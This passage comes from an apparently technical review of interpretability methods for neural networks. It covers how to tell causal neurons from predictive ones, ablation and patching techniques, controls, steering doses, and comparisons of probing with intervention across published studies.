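| M | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

D is the driver in this set, M is a mediator that carries 2 of the 3 units of D's effect, and R is a read-out.

The choice of prompts and metric affects what an ablation can reveal. On requests without a weapon, the neurons are already at zero, so zeroing them changes nothing. Setting each one to 1 instead raises Y by 3 for D, 2 for M and 0 for R. A researcher who counted refusals instead of measuring Y would find no difference between D and M, because zeroing either one stops every refusal.

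Nor do the three total effects prove that M is a mediator. Suppose that M computes u from the prompt without any help from D, and that

Y = 3D + 2M − 3.5

M now gets no input from D, so both are drivers. The neurons have the same activations as before, and the model refuses the same requests. On requests that mention a weapon, Y is still 1.5, and zeroing D, M or R still lowers it by 3, 2 or 0, respectively. The only difference in the table would be that M stays at 1 instead of falling to 0 when D is zeroed. To tell a mediator from a second driver, one therefore has to look at M while intervening on D, or hold M at its normal value and see how much of D's effect is left.

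Real networks are more complicated than this. For instance, zeroing a neuron that contributes to a behaviour may have little effect because a backup neuron takes over.

### What the order of the layers settles

Within one forward pass, a neuron can affect only later layers, at its own token or at later ones. M therefore cannot affect D, and M and R cannot affect each other because they are in the same layer. These rules have no exceptions, so if zeroing a neuron in layer 10 changes an activation in layer 5 during the same pass, the code has a bug.

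Some neurons are read-outs because of their place in the order of computation. A neuron in the last layer, at any prompt token except the final one, affects only the model's prediction of the next prompt token, because no attention block follows to carry its output to another position. That prediction is not used, since the prompt already contains the token. Such a neuron may predict very well whether the model is about to refuse, but zeroing it at that token cannot change the answer. A study that averages a neuron's activation over the whole prompt may still give it a high score.

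In most other cases, layer order doesn't settle the question. It can't distinguish M from R, because both are in the same layer and could influence the same later layers. D comes early enough to affect M but may not do so, as the second version of the example shows. The order also gives no reason to think that the earliest predictive neuron is the cause. A read-out can be in layer 2 as easily as in layer 20 if it responds to something in the prompt and later layers don't use its output.

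### The loop through the generated text

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next forward pass. The graph for a whole answer therefore runs from the prompt to a set of activations, then to the first token of the answer, then to new activations, and so on. A neuron in layer 30 can affect a neuron in layer 2 on the next pass by changing which token is written, which is impossible within a single pass.

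Activity on the tokens of an answer may be an effect of what the model has already written. For example, if a model has started to give the wrong author for a book, later activations may reflect the mismatch between the name and the title. A probe trained on those activations could then identify "hallucination neurons" that became active only because the model had already hallucinated.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much a model's answer to one question changes what it says next. He asked 22 open models yes/no questions such as "Is chess a sport?", wrote either "Yes" or "No" in place of the model's reply, and then asked a different question about the same thing. The two versions of each conversation differed in only one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token. The forced reply shifted the second answer. Removing a single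 direction from the residual stream across a band of layers left at most 17 per cent of the shift in any model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75 per cent in the 19 models trained to follow instructions.

The activity that carries this shift is an effect of the first answer and a cause of the second. Similarly, a neuron that is active halfway through a false answer may be an effect of the falsehood so far and help continue it, even if it had no part in starting it. Zeroing the neuron only on the prompt's tokens tests whether it helps start the false answer, and zeroing it only on the answer's tokens tests whether it helps continue it.

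Detectors of false statements have to deal with the loop too. In *DRIFT* (2026), the AUROC of a hallucination detector for Qwen 2.5 7B rose steadily as the detector received more of the answer, gaining 4.9 points between the first 5 per cent of the tokens and the full text. This fits the idea that the detector relies partly on what the model has already written. But the researchers had trained it on complete answers, so it may also have done worse on fragments because they were unfamiliar. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), researchers training a probe for dishonest intent took the precaution of leaving out the last five tokens of each statement, so that the probe might see "The blue whale is the" but not whether "largest" or "smallest" came next.

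Another way to avoid the effects of text already written is to record activations at the last token of the prompt, as Derogar Odolou and colleagues did. But the model is then about to write its first word, and a probe may succeed by detecting that word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied this problem in models that reason in writing before they answer. Other researchers had found that a probe can sometimes recover the final answer long before the reasoning ends, which looks like evidence that the model has already chosen it. Han and colleagues suspected that such a probe might only be detecting the name the model was about to write.

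Researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and kept the cases it solved. They looked for places where the reasoning was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At the token just before the mention, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent for guessing, while the second was right 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with 86.7 per cent for the first probe and 24.0 per cent for the second.

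The timing supports the same conclusion. A probe recovered the answer 18 per cent of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote it in its conclusion, 39 per cent four tokens before, and 86 per cent one token before. Two tokens after the answer appeared, accuracy had fallen back to 39 per cent. To check that the probe wasn't just too weak, the researchers added an artificial trace of the final answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the trace raised accuracy from 22.1 to 31.7 per cent. The model could still hold the answer in a form this probe can't detect.

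Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a probe that could use all of the preceding reasoning. At the main layer, this probe predicted the final answer 62.8 percentage points better than a baseline that always guesses the most common letter. For the option about to be mentioned, the advantage was only 23.0 points. Even before the reasoning had referred to any option, the probe's advantage on the final answer was 40.2 points. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent. The two experiments used different models, tasks, token positions and probes, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes did not train properly. Some probes for the final answer therefore detect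 little more than the next word while others clearly detect more, and nobody yet knows why.

Neither result shows what the activations do, and the study's interventions do little to resolve the question. The researchers first tried to steer the model towards a different answer at the point where it writes the answer, but this changed none of 400 answers. They had planned this as a check that their steering worked at all, so they drew no conclusion from the rest of that experiment. They then replaced the whole layer-20 vector just before one candidate's name with the vector from just before another's. The model then wrote the second candidate's name in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement vector came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent with no intervention.

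As the researchers say, the effect on the next name is roughly what one would expect, because the vector just before a name must contain the information that later layers use to write it. The difference between the two outcomes is more informative, since it shows that the same activations can have a large effect on the next word and almost none on the conclusion. Whether a neuron is a driver therefore depends on the behaviour metric as well as the set of neurons, and a metric for "the answer" has to specify which tokens it covers.

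### Which evidence each claim needs

Judea Pearl, who did much to found modern causal inference, sorts causal questions into three levels, often drawn as the rungs of a ladder. From lowest to highest, they are association, intervention and counterfactual, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sums up as seeing, doing and imagining. What we can infer about a disease from a symptom is a question of association. Whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache is a question about an intervention. Whether I would still have the headache if I had taken an aspirin an hour ago is a counterfactual question, because it concerns a particular case whose outcome I already know.

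Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability and hold that evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. In the refusal example, claims about neuron M would need the following evidence.

| Claim | Rung | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| M's activation predicts refusal | Association | Recorded activations and labels |
| Zeroing M makes refusal less common on requests of this kind | Intervention | Ablation on a sample of such requests |
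| M passes on part of D's effect | Intervention | Interventions on D that also track or fix M |
| The model would have complied with this request if M had been zero | Counterfactual | The same request run again with only M changed |

An average effect can differ from the effect in any particular case. If half of the requests mention a weapon, zeroing M lowers Y by 1 on average, but it lowers Y by 2 on half of the requests and has no effect on the rest.

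Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as very hard to establish in language models. In their example, a model answers "Paris" to the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the question is what it would have answered if its layer-5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". The standard three-step method infers the background conditions that led to the actual answer (abduction), swaps the activations (action), and computes the new outcome with the background conditions unchanged (prediction). In their view, activation patching carries out only the swap, and the other steps need a structural model that patching doesn't supply.

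This objection seems too strict for a single neuron and a single prompt. The forward pass is a fully known structural model, and its only background condition is the prompt, which the researcher has, so nothing is left to infer. Rerunning the prompt with M set to zero, and with the same random numbers if tokens are sampled, gives exactly the answer the model would have given if M had been zero. The objection has more force when the claim is about a concept, for example that the model would have complied if it had not recognised the weapon. No equation in the network defines "recognising the weapon", so someone first has to show which activations correspond to it.

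A claim such as "M is the refusal neuron" requires still more evidence. Joshi and colleagues separate three things it can mean: M is sufficient, so switching it on produces a refusal; M is necessary, so the refusal would not have happened without it; or M is the only such neuron. In the example, M passes the first two tests. Setting it to 1 on a harmless request raises Y from −1.5 to 0.5, and the model refuses. Setting it to 0 on a request that mentions a weapon lowers Y from 1.5 to −0.5, and the model complies. But D also passes both tests, so M is not unique, and further experiments on M alone would never reveal this.

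In the 186 published claims that Joshi and colleagues examined, this kind of overstatement was more common than the leap from probing to mechanism. In 41 per cent of the claims, the wording was one rung above the evidence, typically because the researchers had patched activations and then wrote of "the circuit" or of what a component "encodes". In another 12 per cent it was two rungs above, as when researchers say that a model "encodes" a concept because a probe succeeded. These figures are rough, because a language model did the original coding, and when seven models coded the same claims, their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

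## How to intervene on neurons, and which controls are needed

Intervening on a neuron means choosing what value to give it, which prompts to use, and what to compare the result with. The same neuron can look important under one set of choices and irrelevant under another, so a reported effect means little unless those choices are reported too.

### What an ablation estimates

Take n prompts x_1 to x_n, a behaviour metric Y, and a value v for neuron i. The estimated effect is

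E_i(v) = (1/n) Σ_k [ Y(x_k) − Y(x_k | do(a_i = v)) ]

E_i(v) is the average total effect with the sign reversed, so a positive number means the behaviour weakens when v replaces the neuron's own activation. If Y is 1 for a false answer and 0 otherwise, E_i(v) is the drop in the hallucination rate.

Testing a set of neurons means changing them all in the same run, because adding up their separate effects can give the wrong answer. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, intervened on pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the two single effects for some pairs and smaller for others. Ablating fifty neurons one at a time may therefore show no effect even if the fifty together produce the behaviour. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so Yan and colleagues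 gave each component a mixture of its own value and a replacement value, and used gradients to find the mixture with the largest effect. On GPT-2 medium, this was 229 times faster than adding components one by one and found sets nearly as good.

### Which value to put in

A neuron's activation on a prompt can be split into its average and the prompt's deviation from that average:

a_i(x) = μ_i + d_i(x)

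Zero ablation removes both a neuron's average activation and its deviation from that average on input x, d_i(x), while mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads. Patching from another input x′ keeps the average and replaces d_i(x) with d_i(x′).

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.3 after plural subjects and 1.7 after singular ones, with a mean of 2.0, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the margin of "are" over "is". On plural prompts, zero ablation lowers the margin by 2.3, mean ablation by 0.3, and patching in the activation from a singular prompt by 0.6. The neuron therefore contributes 0.6 to distinguishing plural from singular. Zero ablation gives almost four times as much because it also removes the 1.7 that the neuron adds to the margin whether the subject is singular or plural.

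Real models also show such differences. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*) picked the 0.1 per cent of neurons that seemed most important for each of 46 tasks, then measured how much intervening on them lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain. The table gives the average drop for Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points.

| Domain | Value from another input | Mean | Zero |
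|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Patching in values from another input reduces performance the most because it adds evidence for a wrong answer, whereas the other two methods only remove evidence for the right one. A 20-point drop from patching is therefore not comparable with a 20-point drop from mean ablation.

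Zero and mean ablation give similar results when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two across grammatical tasks. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models whose mean activations were almost exactly zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means were often further from zero.

Researchers disagree about which method is best. Han, Andreas and colleagues avoid zeros in their main experiments. A neuron may never be at zero in normal use, so the model may fail merely because its input is strange, and they add that averages can cause the same problem. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports steadier results with zero ablation than with mean ablation, in models that score other models' answers. *Thinking Sparks!* also prefers zeros,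 because mean ablation often failed to separate one group of attention heads from another. It claims only that the heads are necessary "under complete removal".

The choice of intervention should depend on the question. Zero ablation shows what would happen if a developer deleted the neuron. Patching from a matched input shows whether the neuron carries the difference between two cases, which is usually the evidence needed for a claim about a behaviour. Patching requires pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Such pairs are easy to write for arithmetic but hard for hallucination, where replacing the neuron's activation with its mean over ordinary prompts is often the practical substitute.

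One can also multiply an activation by a factor α instead of replacing it. Setting α = 0 is zero ablation, and α = 1 leaves the model unchanged. Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most questions, some factor in this range changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. However, scaling can't switch on a silent neuron, because any multiple of zero is zero.

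### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether neurons are necessary for a behaviour. Two other methods test whether they are sufficient. One is to patch their activations into a run without the behaviour and see whether the behaviour appears, as Yavuz did with 12 neurons and the answer "Simba". The other is to ablate every other neuron and see whether the behaviour remains.

A neuron can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, or the reverse. If a model switches to French whenever neuron A or neuron B is active, each is sufficient, but when both are active neither is necessary. Ablating only one of them then has no effect, so an ablation without effect doesn't prove that a neuron only predicts the behaviour. If the switch needs both neurons, each is necessary but not sufficient.

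For a set of neurons C, researchers often report both tests as scores between 0 and 1. Let m(C) be the margin when every neuron outside C is at its mean, m(rest) the margin when only the neurons in C are at their means, m(none) the margin when all neurons are, and m(all) the normal margin. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

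For example, a model might have a margin of 4 normally and 0 with all neurons set to their means. If the margin is 3.8 with only C intact and 0.4 with only C ablated, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, since a low score means that the neurons outside C produce little of the behaviour. A faithfulness of 1 doesn't mean that C could produce the behaviour alone, because all the other neurons still contribute their averages.

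### Attribution patching

Patching each neuron of Gemma 3 4B separately would take 348,160 runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects with two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. For an original prompt x and an alternative x′, the estimated drop in Y from patching neuron i is

(a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) × ∂Y/∂a_i

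The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which Y changes when a_i changes by a tiny amount in the original run. If that rate is constant from a_i(x) to a_i(x′), the product equals the true effect.

Both factors are needed. In this example, the original prompt is "The keys on the table", the alternative is "The key on the table", and Y is the margin of "are" over "is". The table shows three invented neurons.

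| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Difference | Gradient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle but sensitive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Passes number to the verb | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

A probe would rank the read-out highest because it separates the two prompts most clearly, but small changes to it don't affect the verb. Ranking by gradient alone would put the idle neuron first, because activating it would strongly affect the verb. But that neuron is inactive on both prompts, so it can't explain why the answers differ.

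A score of zero refers only to the difference between the two prompts. If the sensitive neuron had an activation of 2 on both prompts, its score would still be zero, even though setting its activation to zero would lower the margin by about 6. Replacing a_i(x′) with 0 makes the score an estimate of the effect of zero ablation, equal to the activation times the gradient.

The method fails when the gradient changes between the two activations. Suppose a later neuron responds only once a_i exceeds 3, so that Y = max(0, a_i − 3), and a_i is 2 on the original prompt and 6 on the alternative. Patching raises Y from 0 to 3. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is also zero, and a neuron with a large effect looks like a read-out. Attention can cause the same problem. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight w becomes large only after the score behind it has changed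 by about log(1/w), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. The gradient at the starting point hardly reflects such a distant change.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the way from 2 to 6 and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.75, and multiplying it by the change of 4 gives the correct value of 3. The method requires one backward pass for each point.

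Attribution patching is much more accurate on some models than on others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested it on two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and compared the estimates with true patching. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089, no better than chance, for π0.5. Some estimates for π0.5 were close to zero or slightly positive where true patching had a clearly negative effect. Most of these involved reversed directions, but leaving out all instructions with reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

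Wulff and Cangelosi patched the residual stream at whole layers. The estimates may be more accurate for single neurons, since patching one is a much smaller change and a straight-line estimate is more accurate over short distances. But nobody could have learned from the estimates alone which of the two robot models to trust. That requires some actual patching, though a small amount may help a lot. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a score for identifying doubtful estimates and a correction that uses second derivatives. Patching only the highest-ranked neurons can expose false positives, but finding neurons that the estimate missed also requires patching a sample of those with low scores.

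### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a behaviour. Researchers had mostly built circuits from attention heads, whole MLP blocks or SAE features because they believed that circuits of single neurons would be too large to manage. Arora and colleagues showed that the large size was partly due to how neurons were measured. Earlier comparisons used the entries of an MLP block's output vector. Using the activations of its hidden units instead made circuits for subject–verb agreement about 100 times smaller.

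They also replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the non-linear steps of the model as fixed multipliers while it computes the gradient. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and RelP holds that factor at its value for the current prompt. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs in the original model. This produced the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier. It was nearly ideal in both faithfulness and completeness, and about as good as circuits of SAE features of the same size.

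For the question about Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 of these with clear descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas", "state" and "say a capital". Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, each time in the expected way. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its neurons had high attribution scores and plausible descriptions.

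These results show that a few hundred neurons can be enough, but they don't rule out that other neurons would also work. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for neuron circuits in five models and six tasks, once with integrated gradients and once with RelP. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.16. Circuits also varied from prompt to prompt. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one prompt. Ablating this recurring core still did serious damage in most tasks.

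### Five controls

The effect of an intervention is evidence about particular neurons only if other explanations for it have been ruled out. Each control in the table rules out one of these explanations.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Random sets with equally many neurons in each layer | "These neurons matter", when removing any others would do the same damage |
| Random sets that are also equally active | "Neurons tied to this label have special influence", when all busy neurons do |
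| New prompts | "This holds in general", when it holds only for the prompts used in the search |
| A check that the output is coherent | "The neurons control the behaviour", when the model has stopped writing sensible text |
| Tests of unrelated abilities | "The neurons serve this behaviour", when they serve everything |

Random sets can account for most of an effect. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88 per cent on average, while ablating random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent. Li and Subramani build the control into their measure of necessity:

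necessity = (accuracy with random set ablated − accuracy with chosen set ablated) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 90 per cent, but falls to 80 per cent when a random set of neurons is ablated and to 35 per cent when the chosen set is ablated, necessity is 0.5.

A single random set may be unusual, so drawing many is better. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, the study of models that assess cognitive impairment from speech, used 20 random sets for each chosen set. The researchers zeroed 0.5 per cent of a model's MLP neurons and measured how its answers shifted between "healthy" and "impaired". Of 24 chosen sets, 7 passed the test. Ablating one of these 7 changed the answer of one model, Kimi-Audio, for 88 per cent of the healthy speakers it had classified correctly, compared with 16 per cent for random sets.

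Their test compares the effect x of the chosen set with the mean ȳ and standard deviation s of the effects of K random sets:

t = (x − ȳ) / (s × √(1 + 1/K))

The question is whether the chosen set differs from other sets of neurons, so the sample size is the number of sets, not the number of recordings. Comparing the chosen set with the random average recording by recording gives many more data points, but when the researchers ran this test on the random sets themselves, 75 to 95 per cent of them counted as special. Removing any set of neurons changes a model's output slightly, and a test across many recordings can detect such a change however unimportant it is.

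Even a good random set may differ from the chosen one in how active its neurons are. Methods that select neurons by activity tend to favour highly active ones, and silencing these changes the residual stream more. The speech researchers therefore drew further random sets, matched layer by layer on how often and how strongly the neurons were active. Six of the eight chosen sets with the largest effects still passed. For one of the other two, most of the matched sets shifted the answers more than the chosen set did, and in the opposite direction. This control may be somewhat too strict, because neurons with matching activity can also share part of the chosen neurons' link to the label.

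New prompts should differ from the old ones in whatever might have led the search to pick the wrong neurons. Li and Subramani selected neurons on 1,000 prompts and tested them on 200 others from the same task. The speech study tested its neurons on different speakers and then, without selecting new neurons, on recordings that other researchers had collected under different conditions. Three of the four sets with the strongest effects also passed on those recordings. All four kept their effect when the study reworded the question or labelled the options with numbers.

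Coherence needs a separate check because common metrics can't detect its loss. The margin between "are" and "is" can change sign in a model that would write neither word, and a model that produces only gibberish gives no false answers. A simple test is the share of neighbouring word pairs that are distinct, which falls when the model repeats itself. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, counts a change in behaviour only if the text passes a test of this kind, using characters instead of words for Chinese. Fluent text longer than about 128 tokens can fail this rough test because long texts reuse word pairs.

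Testing unrelated abilities shows whether neurons serve one behaviour or many. Han, Andreas and colleagues intervened on neurons selected for one language task in six models. Accuracy fell by 20.4 points on other language tasks, but by less than half a point on reasoning tasks. For social reasoning, the gap was smaller (7.9 points against 2.0) and not statistically significant. Larger components can be less specific to a task. When Li and Subramani ablated attention heads and whole MLP blocks that integrated gradients had selected for a task, performance fell by only 0.7 points more than when they ablated components selected for another task. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B cut scores by about 41 per cent on school maths problems and by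 only 1 per cent on general tasks.

A set of neurons can pass all five controls and still have a different role from the one its name suggests. In the speech study, ablation mostly shifted the answers for all recordings in the same direction. For the four strongest sets, adding one constant to every recording's score explained 61 to 91 per cent of the change, and the models still ranked speakers by impairment about as well as before. These neurons largely set how readily a model answers "impaired" rather than how well it recognises impairment. Similarly, ablating a neuron might reduce false answers only by making the model decline more questions, including those it would have got right.

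### How strong an intervention should be

Adding a neuron's vector to the residual stream does nothing if the amount is too small and ruins the output if it is too large. Researchers who test only one amount may therefore conclude that a neuron is inert or destructive when a different amount would have changed the behaviour without ruining the output. Liu's control-window account puts these amounts on a common scale.

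Let r be the stream vector at the neuron's layer, w the vector that the neuron adds, and t the dose, so that the new stream vector is r + t × w. The coherence budget is

B = |r| / |w|

where the bars denote length. B is the dose at which the addition is as long as the stream vector itself. If r has length 100 and w has length 2, B is 50. Dividing the dose by the budget gives g = t/B, which can be compared across neurons and models.

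Later layers rescale the stream before reading it, so what matters is its direction more than its length. For most neurons, w is nearly at right angles to r. The two therefore form the short sides of a right triangle, with lengths 1 and g when measured in units of |r|, and the new stream vector is the long side, with length √(1 + g²). The cosine of the angle between the new vector and w is then

c = g / √(1 + g²)

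Liu calls c the control coordinate. It is 0 without intervention, 0.71 when the dose equals the budget, and approaches 1 as w far outweighs everything else. Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places.

A neuron can control a behaviour only if the trigger, the point on this scale where the behaviour changes, comes before the collapse point, where the text degenerates into repetition or nonsense. Liu acknowledges that this rule is close to a definition. Its value depends on predicting the two points in advance, which so far works better for collapse. In seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, random neurons made the output collapse at an average dose of 1.4 to 1.8 budgets, or a c of about 0.81 to 0.87. In Gemma 3 4B, 0.31 budgets were enough, which is a c of 0.30. On 15 neurons that Liu had not used to develop the account, the predicted collapse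 point was off by 0.14 on average. Predictions of whether control was possible were right for 11 of the 15, but always guessing "yes" would have been right for 10.

The clearest example is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. On prompts of the form "a + b =", the model adds as usual at low doses. From a c of about 0.3 it multiplies instead, and near 0.84 the output collapses. In doses, this window runs from about 0.3 to 1.5 budgets. Checking the answers requires no judgement because the sum and the product are different numbers. In Qwen3-4B, neuron 347 in layer 25 switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. It works even when the prompt asks for English only. For each neuron, Liu also tested ten random neurons from the same layer with similar budgets. None changed the behaviour at any dose, and the model's output stayed coherent.

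These cases also show that an intervention's apparent effect can depend on how many output tokens the researcher examines. The language neuron changes the first token at moderate doses, but near the trigger the switch takes longer, up to 96 tokens at a c of 0.20. The arithmetic neuron took about eight tokens to produce a product and never did so within the first six, whatever the dose. A researcher who looked only at the next token would have concluded that it had no effect.

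That delay helps explain why gradients can miss such neurons. In Qwen 2.5 3B, Liu compared the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores with 19 chosen by a screen that starts from differences in activation between contrasting prompts and removes neurons likely to cause collapse. The screened group included all four known controllers, while the gradient group included none. One reason is that the gradient score grows with the length of w, so it favours neurons with small budgets, which wreck the output at low doses. Another is that the vectors of true controllers hardly affect the next token at tiny doses, and later layers amplify them only at larger ones, as in the threshold example above. Among 61 candidates, the gradient ranked the arithmetic neuron last.

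Four controllers are a small sample, and Liu limits the conclusion to gradients of the next token at the starting point. Integrated gradients, or gradients over a longer output, might do better. The successful screen begins with a difference in activation, the same kind of score a probe would use. Such a score can be a good way to find candidates if researchers then intervene to choose between them.

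Inducing a behaviour with a high dose doesn't show that the neuron produces it in ordinary use. The arithmetic neuron needs a dose of about a third of the stream's length, whereas most neurons' normal activity barely turns the stream towards their vector. The experiment shows that the neuron can make Llama multiply, but Llama may not rely on it when someone asks it to multiply. Ablating the neuron on multiplication problems would test this, by showing whether the model still gets them right.

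## Whether the most predictive neurons are the ones that matter

Researchers who have both a selection score and a measured causal effect for the same units can check whether the best predictors also have the largest effects. This work began with image classifiers and later extended to language models. The results range from no relation to a very close match.

### Selective units in image networks

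In an image classifier, the label is the class of the picture, such as "bedroom". Most of the units are feature maps, each of which responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by its class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The score ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs it was −0.428,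 so the more selective units tended to matter less. Scoring units by mutual information instead gave similar results.

However, average accuracy over all classes is a poor measure of the effect of a unit that responds to one of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, took a network that recognises 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. They also found that removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class. The correlation was weak, with a size of about 0.22 according to Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, who noted that some selective units were critical for a class while many were unimportant.

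*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that redundancy between units may explain why earlier studies, which ablated one unit at a time, reached conflicting conclusions. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, therefore ablated groups of units. For each of 50 classes, they divided every layer of an image network into 16 equal groups by how much more active each unit was on that class than on others, and by how active it was overall. They trained a linear probe on each group, then zeroed the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

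Probes did well with units that were much more active on the class and also with units that were much less active on it. Ablation did the most damage when the units were both selective for the class and highly active. For bookcases, removing that group from one middle layer lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. Removing the units with low activity on the class had no effect. Three other networks showed much the same pattern, though in two of them other groups also mattered.

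Part of this result comes from using zero as the replacement value. A unit that barely activates on pictures of bookcases is already close to zero, so zeroing it changes almost nothing, even if its low activation helps a probe identify them. To test whether the network uses that low activation, one would have to activate the unit on those pictures and see whether the answer changes.

### Two rankings of the same units

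Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, asked the same question about language models, separating information a model encodes from information it uses. They studied grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in two multilingual models, mainly M-BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of a word's vector at a given layer, so they are part of the residual stream, not the MLP.

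Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first orders them by their weights in a linear probe. The second adds neurons one by one, each time choosing the one that most improves a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow a bell curve. The third orders neurons by how much their mean activation differs between classes. They found that the accuracy of a probe trained on the top k neurons often depends more on the type of probe than on the ranking. In many cases, one type of probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the other type was with the top neurons from its own ranking.

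When they gave the same probe different rankings, the Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets of neurons. They then tested the rankings by intervention, in English, Spanish and French. To turn a present-tense word into a past-tense one, for example, they changed each of the top k neurons as follows:

h_i → h_i + α_i × (q_i(past) − q_i(present))

Here q_i(past) is the neuron's mean activation on past-tense words, and α_i falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. The intervention succeeds if the model produces the same word in the other tense, such as "made" instead of "makes". In layer 2 of M-BERT, the difference-of-means ranking succeeded on 38 per cent of words with 30 neurons, and the linear probe's ranking succeeded on 39 per cent with 60. The Gaussian ranking needed 150 neurons to reach 26 per cent. It also did worst in most other cases, although it had been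 the best at selecting small sets of neurons for prediction.

This test favours the difference of means, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference. A ranking based on it therefore picks the neurons that will move furthest. The Gaussian ranking may have done badly partly because its neurons were moved less. So the experiment is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use those neurons than that predictive rankings differ in how well they work for this kind of control.

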